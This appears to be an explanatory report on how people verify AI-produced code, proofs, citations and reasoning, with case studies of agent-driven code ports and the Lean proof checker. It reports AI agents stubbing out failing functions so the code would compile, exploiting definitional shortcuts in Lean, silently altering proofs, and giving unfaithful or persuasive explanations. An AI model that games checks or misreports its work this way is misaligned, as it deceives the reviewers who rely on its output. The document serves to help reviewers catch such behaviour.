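Sumner relied mainly on Bun's tests. They are written in TypeScript and run Bun from the outside, so the same tests work on both versions. On one Linux system they make about 1.4 million checks. Sumner required every test to pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. He did not delete or skip any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running.

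Two more copies of Claude looked for faults in each change before it was accepted. Sumner read selectively. He went over the guide for translating Zig into Rust, checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. He also tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448.

Sumner's monitoring caught at least one problem. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler would have accepted. He noticed that the agents were also writing suspiciously long comments to justify their workarounds, and he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

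Sumner was confident enough to merge the Rust code but not yet to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzzing. In June, Claude Code switched to the new Bun. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which is good evidence that the port was in wide use.

The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), and the team has fixed all of them. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, though some of those fixes came from later work rather than the port. Users seem to be better off, although there may be regressions that nobody has found yet.

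### What comparing the old and new programs can show

A program ported to another language is easier to check than new software because the old version provides the right answer for almost any input. Willison quotes an example from the Ladybird web browser, whose lead developer used AI to port part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. According to Willison, the developer required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output and found no regressions in about 25,000 lines.

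This works well when a program only turns an input into an output. Even then, it covers only the inputs somebody tried, and several of Bun's regressions are examples of what it can miss. A formal proof can cover every possible input, but it takes more work.

One bug came from a line that looked the same in Zig and Rust. The line was an assertion, which checks that something is true while the program runs. In Bun's Zig version, the code inside the assertion always ran. The Rust version used a type of assertion that is left out of the build users receive, so a necessary step inside it was left out too. Developers testing a debug build would have seen nothing wrong.

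Another bug affected very large projects. The translation used a placeholder of 64 where the original used 2,048 or more, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded this limit. A comment next to the number described it as a "stand-in" for a later phase, so a person reading that line would quite likely have caught the mistake.

The lower limit also exposed an old mistake in the Zig code. The agents had copied it, so comparing the two programs would not have revealed it.

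Sometimes the two versions differ and the new one is better. One of Bun's tests expected an error when a file contained 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test. Software could report the difference, but a person had to decide how Bun should behave.

Comparing versions is hardest for a service with many users. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) covers the system through which customers' software reaches Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the new core in about a week. Because users often depend on quirks that no test covers, the engineers checked the new version against the old one and had teams of agents track down the differences.

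A team can measure how well its comparison of an old program with a rewritten one catches errors. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs both programs on the same inputs, then puts deliberate defects, or *seeded errors*, into the new one to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss many of these, a clean result is weak evidence that the programs match. The tool's best verdict is "PROVEN", which is too strong for a comparison on a limited set of inputs.

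### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub took a more gradual approach when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that the project would have been too expensive before AI agents. It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. The team split the work into 128 pull requests and used automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust* (2026).

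*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that nobody read all of this code either, though Toub's teammates did review the work. Spread evenly, the 800,000 lines come to about 6,250 per pull request, and each pull request would take nearly 16 hours to read carefully. Reading the whole program would take 2,000 hours. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Toub put his own time at roughly three weeks.

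GitHub replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, so if something broke after a release, the team had a short list of recent changes to search. Sumner considered working this way but decided against it because the temporary code needed to connect the old and new halves would have caused other problems. His approach made the tests more important, since users could not try the new version until all of it worked.

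### Whether passing the tests is enough

One argument for relying on tests is that a reader would have had little chance of spotting the vanishing assertion, because the Rust line looked right to anyone who knew the Zig one. Readers would also tire over 900 hours of review, which isn't a problem for tests. And Sumner thinks he would never have attempted the port without AI, so users would have kept the old memory bugs. On this argument, a rule that someone must read every line would have protected users from 19 regressions at most, and left them without the fixes.

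Some programmers go further and treat the tests as the specification. Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes to code, has over 42,000 tests. Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub, set agents to work on a new version called Grit, aiming to pass all of those tests. OpenAI built a new product this way, with no old program to copy. In five months, three engineers using its Codex agent merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with around a million lines of code. That is roughly 3,100 lines per engineer per working day, which would have taken nearly the whole day to read carefully.

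One reason for reviewers to understand the code is that tests miss some problems. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed. Osmani (2026) writes in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that many of an old system's constraints exist only in people's heads or in other teams' expectations, and that an unsupervised agent may produce something that "works" but has the wrong design. When the same model writes a feature and its tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both. For example, the discount fix from earlier would pass a test that checks that no customer can use a code twice, even though wholesale customers should be able to.

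Someone also has to understand the code well enough to repair it later. Sumner evidently agrees, because he had the agents copy the structure of the Zig code closely so that his team would still recognise it. His port is better evidence that a team can skip reading code it already understands than that nobody needs to understand the code.

In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of many millions of lines in months. Sumner has since beaten that pace, but van Deursen is thinking of old systems in government and finance, and few of those are likely to have 1.4 million checks that work equally well on the replacement. Without such checks, a team could produce the new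 code just as fast but would have no good way of knowing whether it was right.

Passing tests can be enough for most lines in a port if the tests are extensive, existed before the port and run against both versions. Even then, a person should read the parts where the tests are weakest, such as placeholders, security boundaries, behaviour that differs between debug and release builds, and any changes to the tests. For a new feature, the tests are only as good as somebody's understanding of what the feature should do, so at least one person needs to understand the design and know what the tests do not cover.

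The kernel and LLVM projects require more than this. Sumner read a lot of his port but not all of it, so he could not have submitted it to either project under their current rules. Their strictness makes sense because a company can accept the risk of its own unread code and pay its staff to fix the results, whereas a stranger who sends unread code to an open project leaves that work to its volunteer maintainers.

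## What can be checked cheaply, what costs more, and what cannot be checked

Reviewers in law, publishing, auditing and programming do much of the same work. They all check that sources exist, which usually takes a minute or two. A lawyer looks up a case, an editor looks up a reference, an auditor asks for the contract behind a figure, and a programmer confirms that a software library exists. Other checks take hours in any of these jobs. For a few properties of an AI output, no reviewer can get a reliable answer before the decision is due.

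The table runs roughly from cheap to expensive. The times are estimates for a competent reviewer who already has access to the sources.

| Property | Cheapest reliable check | Rough time per claim | What the check leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A source exists | Look it up and compare the title, authors and date | 1–2 minutes, or seconds with software | Whether it says anything relevant |
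| A quotation is exact | Search the source for the words | 1–3 minutes | What the surrounding text says |
| The arithmetic is right | Recalculate it | Seconds to 5 minutes | Whether these were the right numbers and the right formula |
| The code passes its tests | Run the tests | A few minutes, plus computer time | Behaviour that no test covers |
| The source supports the claim | Read the passage and the text around it | 5–30 minutes | Whether the source is right, and whether others disagree |
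| The reasoning holds | Follow each step and look for counterexamples | 10 minutes to several days | Whether the starting assumptions are true |
| Nothing important is missing | Go through the full record and list what belongs in the output | Hours or days for the whole output | Anything that the record itself lacks |
| The judgement is sound | Have a second expert decide independently | As long as the first decision took | Who is right if they disagree |
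| A forecast is right | Wait | Weeks to years | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
| The stated reasons are the real ones | None by reading; changing the stated factor and rerunning the tool gives partial evidence | Minutes to hours per factor | Factors that nobody thought to change |

It makes sense to start with the easy checks, because a claim that fails one doesn't need the harder ones. If the auditor can't find the contract, it no longer matters whether the contract supports the figure.

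A second opinion is more useful for exposing a bad judgement than for confirming a good one. In an experiment, NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers, and Dougherty and Kiesler report that a different committee would have changed about half of the conference's programme. The organisers concluded that the process identified poor papers well but was bad at identifying good ones.

Forecasts are even harder to check, because one outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If a model gives a borrower a 70% chance of repaying and the borrower defaults, the forecast may still have been a good one. The lender can learn more from 100 borrowers who were each given a 70% chance, since about 70 of them should repay if the forecasts are accurate. Someone who has to approve a loan today can check the income figures behind the forecast and the model's past record, but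 can't check whether the forecast for that borrower is right.

### Why checking can cost less than producing

Suppose someone asks a model for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8051. A person working by hand would probably try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and succeed on the 23rd try, with 83. If the model answers "83 and 97", the reviewer can check the answer with one multiplication.

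A reviewer can check the model's factors of 8051 by multiplying them, no matter how the model found them. It may have tried every prime, used the fact that 8051 is 90² − 7², or guessed. The gap in difficulty between factoring and multiplying grows quickly with the size of the numbers, and a widely used kind of encryption depends on it.

In several rows of the table, an answer takes much longer to find than to check. A researcher might spend a day searching an archive for a sentence that settles a question, but a reviewer can confirm in a minute that the sentence is there. A programmer might need a week to find the cause of a crash, but can soon see whether the program still crashes after the fix.

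Now suppose the model's answer is that 8053 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is true, but there is no pair of numbers the reviewer can multiply to check it. The reviewer has to try dividing by all 24 primes up to 89, which is slightly more work than finding the factors of 8051. Mathematicians have shortcuts for checking large primes, but there is usually no shortcut for checking a summary of a case file.

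### Omissions

The claim that nothing important is missing is like the one about 8053. Suppose an AI tool writes a two-page summary of an employee's 200-page personnel file for a dismissal hearing. The summary makes 30 claims and gives a page number for each. At two minutes per claim, the reviewer can confirm all 30 in an hour. But the summary may have left out a letter on page 143 in which the employer withdrew a warning. To discover the omission, the reviewer has to read the whole file, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes a page, and recognise that the letter matters.

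The time it takes to look for omissions depends on the length of the file, not of the output. A shorter summary is quicker to check for accuracy but leaves more out.

Some omissions are worded as ordinary claims, such as a statement in a brief that no court has ever rejected an argument. A reviewer could refute this in minutes with one contrary decision, but could not confirm it with any number of favourable ones. The reviewer can ask for a narrower statement, such as "a search of this database for these terms on 3 December found no such decision", which another person can check by repeating the search.

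A reviewer can check for omissions with less work by listing what the output should contain before reading it, as an auditor may do with a company's risks. For a lease, the list would include the rent, the term, the repair duties and any right to end it early. This catches missing items that an experienced person would expect to see, but not a missing unusual clause that nobody thought to list.

Checking which files the tool looked at also helps. Coding agents often narrow a large project to a few files before they start work, and Jarmak points out that a file the agent leaves out at that stage is unavailable in every later one. Someone who reads only the finished change may see no sign that the file exists. The list of files the agent opened takes a minute to read, and a person who knows the project may notice immediately that one is missing.

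### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, software can fully check whether a proof's reasoning holds. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people nearly always leave it to a computer.

Lean is the best-known program for checking mathematical proofs. A mathematician or a model writes each step as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones, however convincing it looks. Proofs can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that human experts have checked.

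When a proof assistant such as Lean has checked a proof, the reviewer no longer has to follow it, but still has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the assumptions it makes. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, a 2026 paper on using Lean in engineering, says of the proof checker that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements".

Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose a model writes a Lean file that defines a prime as any odd number, so that 1 and 9 both count as prime. The proof then takes one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Every step is valid and Lean accepts the file, but the theorem it proves is about odd numbers rather than primes. A reviewer would find no mistake in the proof itself but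 would see the problem within seconds of reading the definition.

Assumptions can fail in a similar way. If a theorem begins "suppose a number is both even and odd", a valid proof can reach any conclusion, because no such number exists.

These are toy examples, but AI agents do find such shortcuts. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks in one project because of a shortcut in a definition, not because the agents had found real proofs.

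Other slips do no lasting harm because they make the statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The faulty version does not exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts this version as grammatical but will never accept a proof of it.

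Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes a tool that picks out the definitions that can affect what a theorem means. The tool cut the number of items to read by 94–99% on average in three projects made up mostly of proofs, but by only 27% in one made up mostly of definitions.

Buzzard's hardest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against slips of the Fermat kind, because a list with a group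 missing would be false and so impossible to prove. It is weaker evidence against slips of the Goldbach kind, where an overly broad definition makes the theorem easier to prove.

Some authors now state exactly what they checked, so readers can tell what they vouch for. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) has more than 1.9 million lines of Lean, and its authors do not think reading them all would be a meaningful test. They take responsibility for the theorem, the definitions and the results they import. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. The author read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix, and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean.

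### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 related to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge published no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need about four working years to read that many pages without stopping to think.

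Mathematicians confirmed the proof in a day. Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof the week before, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers each of them:

1. **Is the statement the right one?** Alpöge proved the version that was already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. It is only a few lines long. It states that wherever the zeta function is zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, apart from the known exceptions at negative even numbers.
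2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** A file could contain a theorem with the right name and a changed definition underneath. The community therefore wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. **Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through?** Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

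In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of checks he ran with Claude Code. He reports that the copy of Mathlib matches the official one byte for byte and that the theorem relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One checker took about 28 minutes on a large computer, and another took just over three. An older version of the faster checker declined the proof because it did not support one construction in it, which Sutherland distinguishes from a rejection.

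The fourth question became more pressing during 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found a spate of them in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked. He wrote the faster of Sutherland's two checkers, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

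This is about as strong as a check can get, and very little of it depended on anyone's attention. But it doesn't explain why the theorem is true, which is what mathematicians usually want most from a proof. A person still has to work that out and decide whether the ideas are useful elsewhere.

### When a check passes and the claim is still wrong

Many AI-written mathematics papers come with Lean code attached, but checking the code does not check the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the polynomial is 1, but that product is −1.) When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, but the written proof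 was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean result needs five, which makes it weaker. They claim only that the Lean code does not prove everything in the paper, not that the paper is wrong.

The code may not be about the paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In one case, the paper settles a question from 1960, but the code proves only a corollary.

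A common form of this problem is a real source that does not support the claim. Suppose someone writes in a hospital briefing that longer breaks cut nurses' medication errors by 30%, and cites a real study of nurses' breaks that measured only tiredness. The study exists, the link works and the title fits. These checks make the claim look more reliable, but none of them tests whether the study supports the 30% figure.

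Even careful people make claims that their sources don't support. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) compared 15 claims in a draft with their sources and found that five failed. One contradicted its source, and the other four were broader than the evidence. The paper's author had read the sources and was under no deadline. The sample is small and comes from one person, but checking only that the references existed would not have exposed any of the five errors.

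Software is most useful for the checks that take the least effort. Even confirming that a source exists takes some care. For the *CiteAudit* (2026) test set, researchers searched databases and publishers' sites by hand and compared the authors, year and other details. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested automatic tools on fake references of varying difficulty. Looking up the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, caught 57% of the easiest fakes but only about 10% of the harder ones.

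Asking a chatbot whether a reference is valid can be less accurate than guessing at random. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy even with web search. Those models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

Checking whether a cited source supports a claim is harder to automate. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that compares a manuscript's claims with the papers they cite. It typically checks about 60 claims in 11 minutes, far faster than a person. In tests, though, a small model gave the right verdict only 59% of the time when given the relevant passages, and 54% when the tool had to find them. The released version uses a stronger model. Such a tool can help a reviewer choose which claims to read first, but anyone who relies on its verdicts needs to know how often they are wrong.

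### Making an output easier to check

The person who requests an output can make it faster to check by asking for a page number and the exact sentence behind each cited claim. If a claim cites only a 300-page report, the reviewer may need an hour to find the relevant passage. With the page number and sentence, it takes about a minute. The reviewer will also quickly discover an invented page number, whereas a false claim attributed only to "the report" could go unnoticed through several readings.

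Calculations are also easier to check when they show their inputs and sources. If a report says only "Costs rose 12%", the reviewer has to find the figures before checking the claim. If it says "Costs rose 12%, from £4.00 million (page 29) to £4.48 million (page 31)", the reviewer can easily check both figures and the percentage, and can see that nobody has adjusted for inflation. For longer calculations, a spreadsheet with working formulas is better than a table of results because the reviewer can see whether a total omits the last row.

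*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* caught those five failures by requiring an exact quotation and a source location for every figure. Software blocked publication until every figure had both. One figure had appeared in two places, credited to a different part of an experiment in each, and nobody had noticed. The final list has 26 claims, one of which is labelled as the author's own arithmetic so that reviewers don't waste time looking for a source that doesn't exist.

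The most useful attachment for finding omissions is a list of the documents the tool read, the ones it skipped and the terms it searched for. The list does not show that the tool understood what it read, but a skipped folder is a good place to start looking for what it missed.

Some of this would be unreasonable to ask of a junior colleague, who might spend longer on the page references than on the memo, but a model can add them in seconds. Lean proofs are an extreme example, since writing one by hand usually takes far longer than writing an ordinary proof. As models make evidence quicker to produce, reviewers can reasonably demand more of it.

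But references also influence where the reviewer looks. An exact quotation can mislead, like the sentence about boilers in the tenant's brief, so the reviewer should still open the page and read the surrounding text. The table therefore allows at least five minutes for a support check.

### Whether the model's written reasoning is a check

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, and most will explain an answer afterwards if asked. A reviewer who approves a result because the explanation seems sensible is assuming that it accurately describes how the model works. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimates that about 22% depend on the same assumption about the written reasoning.

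Reading the reasoning can expose errors. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. An attentive reader would notice the change and know that the written steps did not produce the final answer, even though that answer is correct.

An explanation can serve as an argument for the answer or as a report of how the model produced it. To check an argument, a reviewer must compare its premises with the sources and follow each step, not merely find it plausible. If the argument holds, so does the answer, even if the model reached it another way, just as 83 × 97 = 8051 however the model found the factors.

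A reviewer cannot tell from reading an AI's explanation whether it describes how the AI reached its answer. When researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it partly relied on something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked how it had done the sum, its explanation described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method gives the right answer, so nothing in the text would make a reader suspicious.

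*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often models disclose an improper influence on their answers. Twelve models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint planted in the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changed the answer, individual models mentioned it between 40% and 90% of the time. A keyword search found such admissions in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers, which are usually the part a reviewer sees.

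These figures are rough. Young notes that different ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 13 percentage points apart, and Barez and colleagues mention a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. Planted hints are also artificial, but a manager's email in a case file saying "I assume we're refusing this one" has much the same effect.

The written steps seem to matter more on hard problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. On school-level maths problems, Gemma-2-9B went on to a wrong answer only 4% of the time, so it mostly ignored the altered step. When they altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the figure was about 65%. Jia and Mu worry that on hard tasks the error spreads before someone supervising the model as it works can step in, but a reviewer who reads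 the steps before signing can still catch it. The models tested were small and fairly old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

The text of a model's reasoning does not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from each point in its reasoning to see how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model doubted its own work in two sentences that looked almost interchangeable. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges were poor at telling such steps apart. Du and colleagues did not test human readers, who would have had only the same text.

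An answer can be correct even if the model's explanation of how it reached it is untrue. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports no consistent link between how faithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. If only the answer matters, as in a tax calculation, the reviewer can check the calculation and ignore whether the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

The real reason for a decision matters when it determines whether the decision is acceptable. A bank may refuse a loan because the applicant's income is too low, but not because of the applicant's ethnicity, and the two refusal letters could be identical. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be self-consistent, describes testing the stated reason by changing the factor cited as decisive in the model's explanation and seeing whether the answer changes. The bank could raise the income in a copy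 of the application and run the tool again, several times if its answers vary. If the tool still recommends refusal, something other than income was enough for a refusal. If it now recommends approval, income mattered, but ethnicity may have mattered too, and the bank has to vary that separately.

A loan officer who can't rerun the tool can't do any of this, but can still set aside the model's explanation, decide from facts that someone has checked, and personally write the reasons for the refusal.

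## How many errors reviewers miss, and the effect of length and persuasive writing

Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested the effect of adding written reasons to an AI recommendation. People followed the recommendation more often when it came with reasons, but they did not make better decisions than people who saw the recommendation alone. A loan officer who ignores a model's explanation and decides from checked facts may therefore lose very little.

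### Recommendations with and without reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment using 48 real entries to a 2024 health competition at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In it, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which entries were good enough for the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions, chosen at random: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or that recommendation with a written rationale.

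Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual criteria, including a rationale made no significant difference to whether screeners followed it. On matters of opinion, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons, and experts were as susceptible to this as the other screeners.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a second 2025 paper by the same team on the 3,002 decisions, reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but that adding a rationale did not improve decisions further. A revised version from 2026 reports a worse result for rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improved decisions while written reasons did not,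 "despite inducing higher compliance". The written reasons also led screeners to reject more entries that an independent panel thought should have advanced.

That panel had four members, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, so a "wrong" decision here means one that four experts disagreed with. The experts could have been wrong about some entries. But the researchers measured both AI groups against the same panel, so their mistakes wouldn't obviously favour one group.

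The revised paper's explanation is that screeners read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry. The mouse-tracking data partly fit this explanation. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual objections overrode them more often, especially when they had the rationale. However, screeners chose how much to click, and those who already doubted the AI would have had more reason to look around.

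### What professionals miss

The MIT Solve screeners were taking advice about other people's proposals, whereas Biro and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to signing off a draft. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, and four of the replies contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to fix the errors adequately, a catch rate of only 25–35%.

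Radiologists did about as badly when a supposed AI gave them the wrong category for a mammogram. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
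| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy*, Yesil (2026) reports a similar pattern among dentists. Visual AI alerts did not make them more accurate overall, and the dentists whom wrong alerts could mislead were the less experienced ones.

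Training in the use of AI does not seem to stop reviewers from missing errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who could consult error-free AI advice with doctors whose AI advice contained errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a diagnostic score of 84.9% for the first group and 14 points less for the second. Both groups had AI, so the difference measures the harm from bad advice compared with good advice, although the newsletter attributes it to AI exposure. The trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without AI advice.

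Feedback on outcomes may not help reviewers much. The Russian site Medical Insider reports two online experiments in which 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, while an AI sorted the patients into those more and less likely to respond. The sorting was wrong, but many doctors kept following it even though they learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, and so could have noticed the error.

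Some human reviews work well. *For the record*, a literature review on automated clinical notes, reports that human correction cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Dictation errors are often easy to notice because a misheard word makes the sentence nonsensical, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well.

Reviewers can also catch a well-written invented detail if it is concrete enough. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invented item in 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who used that draft removed the item, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions, but doctors writing the same notes by hand left out the same items more often than not, so those items may not have mattered much.

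### Longer outputs

A written rationale makes an output longer, may make it look more careful, and gives reasons for a conclusion. These effects are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

The main effect of length is to leave less time for each claim. A reviewer who has 30 minutes for 15 claims can spend two minutes on each, which is enough to look up a source. With 60 claims, the reviewer has 30 seconds for each and can do little more than read. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong in either case, and that the catch rate falls from 80% to 30% because the reviewer is rushed. The reviewer then misses 0.15 errors on average in the short output and 2.1 in the long one, 14 times as many for four times the length. The two catch rates are invented, but the direction agrees with Cohen's finding at Cisco that programmers who read code faster found fewer defects per line.

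Few experiments vary only the length of an AI output and count the errors people miss, but there is better evidence about how length affects confidence. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. So a long output may leave reviewers less time for each claim and make them feel less need to check.

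AI drafts tend to be long. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, and reports that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and that nearly all needed editing. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors and found that AI drafts were often too long and that they skipped follow-up questions. A doctor who is busy cutting irrelevant paragraphs may not notice that those questions are missing.

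### Polished writing

Before language models, a clear and well-organised memo was weak evidence that its author had taken care. A model writes as smoothly about an invented court case as about a real one, so a reviewer can no longer infer much from how well a memo is written.

Shymanski and colleagues (2025) found that users were equally satisfied with explanations they could act on and with "placebic" ones, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. A satisfied reviewer may still catch an error, but has less reason to open the source.

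A confident answer can also stop people from noticing that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham* (PCWPlus, *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*). *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, with access to bad AI advice, the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 9% and the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%. Film trivia differs from professional review, but the drop in "I don't know" answers is worrying because a reviewer who realises they don't know will often go and look.

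In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote explanations of roughly equal length in neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive styles. People relied on the AI most after reading the neutral explanations. The extreme style used exaggerated and manipulative language, and readers seem to have noticed. A reviewer who watches only for obvious persuasion will therefore miss the more effective kind of text, which sounds neutral and competent.

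### Persuasive arguments

Marusich and colleagues also measured accuracy, which many persuasion experiments don't. Their 320 participants read a description of a person and GPT-4o's prediction of whether that person would pass a course or earn more than a certain amount. The model was right about 67–76% of the time. All but one group also saw an explanation.

The explanations did not significantly change how often people were right. They made people follow the model more often, and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. Of the people who saw only the prediction, 30% did better than the model, compared with about 31% of those given neutral explanations and 23% of those given persuasive ones, though that difference was not statistically significant.

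A model can argue for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), researchers asked models to explain incorrect answers, and the explanations made those answers look right to people and to other models. The models often reframed the question or selected details that supported the answer. A reviewer can counter the reframing by going back to the original question and checking whether the output answers it.

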